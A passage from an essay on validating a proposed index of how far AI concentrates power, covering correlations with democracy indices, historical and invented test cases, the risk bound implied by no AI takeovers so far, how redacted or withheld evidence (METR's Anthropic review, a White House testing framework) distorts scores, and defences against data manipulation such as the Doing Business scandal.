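Two indices that use the same sources will agree even if the sources are wrong. Suppose 60% of the variation in each index comes from the same news reports and the rest is unrelated noise. Their correlation will be 0.6 whether or not the reports are true. McMann and colleagues call this sort of agreement "mechanical". The same problem weakens V-Dem's figures above. The Unified Democracy Scores include Polity, so agreement with both counts for less than two independent confirmations.

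Indices with separate sources can still share errors, such as the growing harshness that Little and Meng suspected among experts.

Agreement within an index can mislead in the same way. The seven components of Freedom House's two ratings all correlate with one another at 0.86 or more. Democratic institutions may be that closely related, but Coppedge and colleagues suspect that coders form a general idea of how democratic a country is and let it influence every answer. The researchers admit that V-Dem has the same problem, and hope that narrower questions reduce it.

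One way to test for a shared error is to look where its suspected cause is absent. In V-Dem's data, corruption rises worldwide from the 1960s to about 2000. That could merely mean that newspapers had begun to report more of it, so McMann and colleagues looked separately at countries with no free press and found the same rise. This is decent evidence against the newspaper explanation, although experts on those countries may have read foreign papers.

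### Is it a democracy index under another name?

The most important test for an AI index is whether it provides information that a democracy index or a table of national incomes would not. CORDA's pilot would have trouble passing this test because three-quarters of its indicators measure democracy in general.

A plain correlation is a start, but measurement error makes two indices look more different than they are. The standard correction is:

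corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of index 1 × reliability of index 2)

Suppose the AI index's overall score correlates at 0.80 with V-Dem's liberal democracy index, and the two have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation is 0.80 ÷ √(0.80 × 0.90), or about 0.94. The AI index would then measure almost the same thing as V-Dem's, but less reliably.

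Some overlap is right, because elections and courts belong in both. The builders should therefore test each component and write down the correlations they expect before they see any. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods. Two measures of one trait should agree more than one method's measures of two traits. These invented figures show what that would look like:

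| Comparison | If the index works | If coders rate a general impression |
|---|---|---|
| Coders' ratings of human cooperation, and inspections of government systems | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Coders' ratings of human cooperation, and their ratings of elections | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Coders' ratings of elections, and V-Dem's clean elections index | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The third row is the comparison most projects would publish first, and it can't distinguish a good index from a bad one.

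Wealth needs more careful treatment because rich governments can buy more AI, so their need for human cooperation may actually fall faster. Researchers could predict each country's dispersal score from its democracy score and income per person, then examine the gaps between actual and predicted scores. If country B scores 0.2 lower than predicted, inspectors should find that B has automated more of its army or civil service than similar countries. If they find no such pattern across countries, the gaps are probably noise, and people would do better to use V-Dem's scores, which are free.

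### No extreme case to test against

Nobody has yet used AI to take extreme power, so no list of takeovers exists against which to check the warnings. The absence of takeovers is also less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose 200 countries have had capable AI for five years, which makes 1,000 country-years with no takeover. A common rule of thumb puts the highest risk compatible with zero events, at the usual 95% level, at:

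3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3% per country per year

Across 200 countries, that would be 0.6 takeovers a year, or one every 20 months. Five years without a takeover can't rule out a risk that high, even if we generously assume that the risk stays constant as AI improves.

**Past rulers who stopped needing their subjects** are the nearest historical substitute. Oil states are one example, but East Germany may be a better one because its government could rely on Soviet soldiers. Soviet tanks crushed an uprising there in 1953. In 1989, the Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, and the government's control collapsed within weeks. A good measure of human cooperation should score East Germany low for the years when Moscow would send troops and higher once it would not, even though its constitution and sham elections hardly changed in between.

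Coders who know how 1989 ended will find this test easy, so they should get files that stop at a certain date and disguise the names, mixed with files on countries where nothing comparable happened. Few suitable cases exist, so even a good result would be imprecise. If the index caught eight of ten cases, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Historical cases can show whether an index detects rulers who don't need their subjects, but even East Germany's rulers needed foreign soldiers, so the past can't show whether the index would detect rulers who need nobody.

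Present-day partial cases involve the right technology. When a tax office's staff go on strike, or its AI supplier has an outage, everyone can see how much work continues. Coders could estimate this beforehand, and researchers could check whether events the coders gave a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. These results are hard to extend to extreme cases. An office that runs for two weeks without staff may break down in the third month, and strikers who expect to return may leave the systems in good order.

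**Invented cases** can be as extreme as the researcher wants. Coders could rate two descriptions of a country that are identical except that, in one, machines have replaced the riot police. That version should get a lower score for human cooperation but the same score for elections. This is an easy way to identify coders who base every score on a general impression. It can't show whether the definition is right, or whether coders would find out about the machines in a real country.

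All three tests are worth using because they fail in different ways. An index that passed them would be trustworthy enough to justify an audit, but probably not emergency powers.

### Why the missing evidence is not a random sample

Coders can see all the facts of an invented case, but a real government or company chooses many of the facts they see. Random gaps in the evidence, such as a clerk losing one file in ten, do little harm to an average. Gaps do much more harm when people hide the most damaging files. McMann and colleagues warn that data on sensitive topics such as corruption are probably not missing at random. The problem should be worse when measuring power, because the ability to withhold evidence is itself a form of power.

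Evidence can stay hidden from the public even when a company gives outsiders access to it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave evaluators private data on how much AI was speeding up its research, which bears directly on how far a company might pull ahead of its rivals. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

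That is a reasonable motive, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. But a coder could not check METR's conclusion. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. The same is true of scores. A coder could reasonably adopt METR's conclusion, with a wide margin of uncertainty, but would be trusting METR rather than measuring anything.

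Redaction can change a score without anyone lying. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's commentary (Brinsa, 2026), reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up the company's research a lot, but by a factor of less than 2. In the private version, according to the commentary, the company conceded that the true figure might be above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but a coder with the public version would have recorded "below 2", and one with the private version would have recorded "about 2, perhaps more". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

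Governments withhold evidence too. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which it has not published (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get it, and in September the government released 132 pages that revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as a September agreement.

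The request covered the framework's text, its legal authority and the identity of its "trusted partners". An index would need these facts to judge who sees the most capable models early and who could stop the government from abusing its role. Some of the secrecy may be justified, since the government cites national security among its reasons. The government did have to list the records it withheld, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the list includes a seven-page document dated 31 July with the framework's title. Coders can therefore record that the evidence exists and that the government refused to release it, which is more informative than a blank entry.

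### How ignoring gaps rewards secrecy

Suppose country B classifies everything about its automated army and civil service. Coders can no longer rate human cooperation, where B's true score is 0.1, but they can still see the four components on which it scores 0.9. The result depends on what they do with the gap:

| Treatment of the gap | B's average dispersal score | B's warning score |
|---|---|---|
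| No gap: coders see everything | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Leave the component out | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Assume the worst (0) | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Assume the best (1) | 0.92 | 0.10 |

Leaving the component out raises B's average above country A's 0.80 and cuts its warning score from 0.90 to 0.10. B now looks like the safest country in the example because it kept its most dangerous feature secret. Assuming the worst about the component overstates the danger only slightly here, but it would greatly overstate the danger in a country whose secrets were harmless.

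The AI Pluralism Index publishes all three treatments. As Mushkani, in *Measuring What Matters*, explains, it scores AI producers on how far the people they affect can shape their decisions, under four headings: participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability. It counts only evidence that outsiders can inspect, so documents behind a login or a confidentiality agreement earn nothing. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and coverage is the share of indicators with any evidence:

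known-only score = average of the indicators with evidence

evidence score = known-only score × coverage

optimistic score = evidence score + (1 − coverage)

The evidence score treats every unknown as 0, and the optimistic score treats it as 1. The index calculates both scores for each heading and averages the four results.

In the pilot, coverage ran from about 15% to 40%, with a median near 18%. OpenAI had a known-only score of 0.32 with 40% coverage, and Anthropic had 0.20 with 28%. If coverage was the same under all four headings, the full ranges would be roughly:

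| Company | Evidence score | Known-only score | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

OpenAI leads on the first two scores and trails on the third, so the pilot can't show which company is more pluralistic. Publishing the ranges is much better than hiding this problem. Mushkani recommends the evidence score to governments buying AI, and the known-only score, alongside the full range, to researchers. The second recommendation is risky for an index of power, because people tend to quote the known-only score without the range, and that score rewards secrecy.

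Treating every unknown as 0 has a cost as well. A small nonprofit may lack the staff to document what it does, while a large company can afford to publish policies that it doesn't follow. Mushkani acknowledges that producers could game the index this way. An index of power should therefore record why each piece of evidence is missing:

| Reason for the gap | What the warning measure should use |
|---|---|
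| Nobody has looked | The full range, until someone looks |
| The holder refused, and no outsider has seen the evidence | The worst plausible value |
| The holder refused, but an independent auditor has seen the evidence | The auditor's range |
| The auditor may not even give a range | The worst plausible value |

Under these rules, a company with a good reason for secrecy can protect its score by letting an auditor in, and B loses most of its reward for classifying its records. The rules will sometimes be unfair to an honest army that can't admit auditors, which is a reason to attach only modest duties to a warning based on missing evidence.

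Researchers can use invented cases to measure how much hiding evidence raises a company's score. If coders with a complete file give the company an average dispersal score of 0.3, and coders with a redacted version give it 0.6, the redactions raised the score by 0.3.

### When someone changes the numbers

People falsify scores as well as hide evidence, although hiding evidence is safer. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In 2021, WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired to investigate, found that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leaders. The changes raised China from 85th to 78th, the same rank as the year before. At the time, the Bank was seeking more capital from its member governments, and China was one of the most important. WilmerHale also found irregularities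 in the 2020 edition's data, including changes that favoured Saudi Arabia.

The Bank then ended the report. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive when staff altered China's data, denied wrongdoing. By then she headed the International Monetary Fund, whose board kept her on after finding that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly.

None of the validation tests would have caught this, because altering one country out of 190 barely changes a correlation, and a rank that stays at 78th attracts no attention. The cause was that the Bank graded the governments that owned and funded it. An AI index that took money or computing power from the companies it rated would have the same conflict of interest.

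Governments can also raise a score without falsifying anything, by improving little beyond what the index measures. *Doing Business* covered rules in one city per country, or two in the largest countries, so a government could rise in the ranking by speeding up a few procedures there. If an AI index sampled only arrest warrants to test whether officials could refuse a decision, a government could leave warrants to people and automate everything else.

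India's government celebrated the country's rise from 142nd to 63rd in *Doing Business* over five years, but it rejects the country's democracy ratings. After Freedom House and V-Dem downgraded India in 2021, its foreign minister dismissed the raters as self-appointed custodians of the world. A 2022 paper from the prime minister's economic advisory council argued that such indices rest on the opinions of a few unknown experts and recommended that Indian think tanks produce their own.

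Open Magazine's *A Flawed Measure of Democracy* makes a similar case against V-Dem, whose 2024 report ranked India 104th of 179 countries for liberal democracy. The article complains that readers can't learn who the coders are. It also objects that V-Dem has classed India as an electoral autocracy since 2019, the same rating it gives India for 1975 and 1976, when the government had suspended basic freedoms under the Emergency. It concludes that only biased experts could explain the ratings.

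The complaint about secrecy is fair, although V-Dem has good reasons to be secretive. The comparison with the Emergency is weaker, because two periods can share a class without having the same score. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the magazine's main evidence is that India holds its elections on time, and a country can do that while its press and courts lose their independence. But V-Dem can't refute a charge of bias by pointing to its correlation with Freedom House, since critics accuse both of the same bias. It could answer the charge better by disguising recent events in India, mixing them with events from other countries, and asking coders from several regions to rate them. If India's ratings rose when the coders didn't know which events were Indian, that would support the critics' charge.

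An AI index should expect more pressure than V-Dem gets, because the companies it rates would have billions of dollars at stake. Each of the main defences has a cost:

| Defence | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Take no money or computing power from anyone the index rates | Pressure from funders | A smaller budget, and perhaps less access |
| Lock the data before calculating scores, and publish a log of every later change | Quiet alterations like those to China's data | Slower correction of real mistakes |
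| Publish anonymous individual ratings and the code | Unexplained scores | A risk that someone identifies coders in small countries |
| Choose some of the decisions to inspect at random, without notice | Improvements only where coders look | Less comparable scores from year to year |
| Let staff report pressure to an outside body | Orders from senior managers | Time spent on unfounded complaints |
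| Give everyone the same period to challenge a draft score with evidence | Factual errors, and claims that nobody listened | An advantage for governments and companies with large legal teams |

The right of reply needs the most careful design, because it gives the people under assessment a legitimate way to lobby. They should see the evidence behind their own draft score, but not the thresholds it is close to or anyone else's rank. Their reply should be public, and only coders should be able to change a rating in response. If B's government says its army still depends on soldiers, the coders should ask to inspect the army's systems and not change the score until they have.
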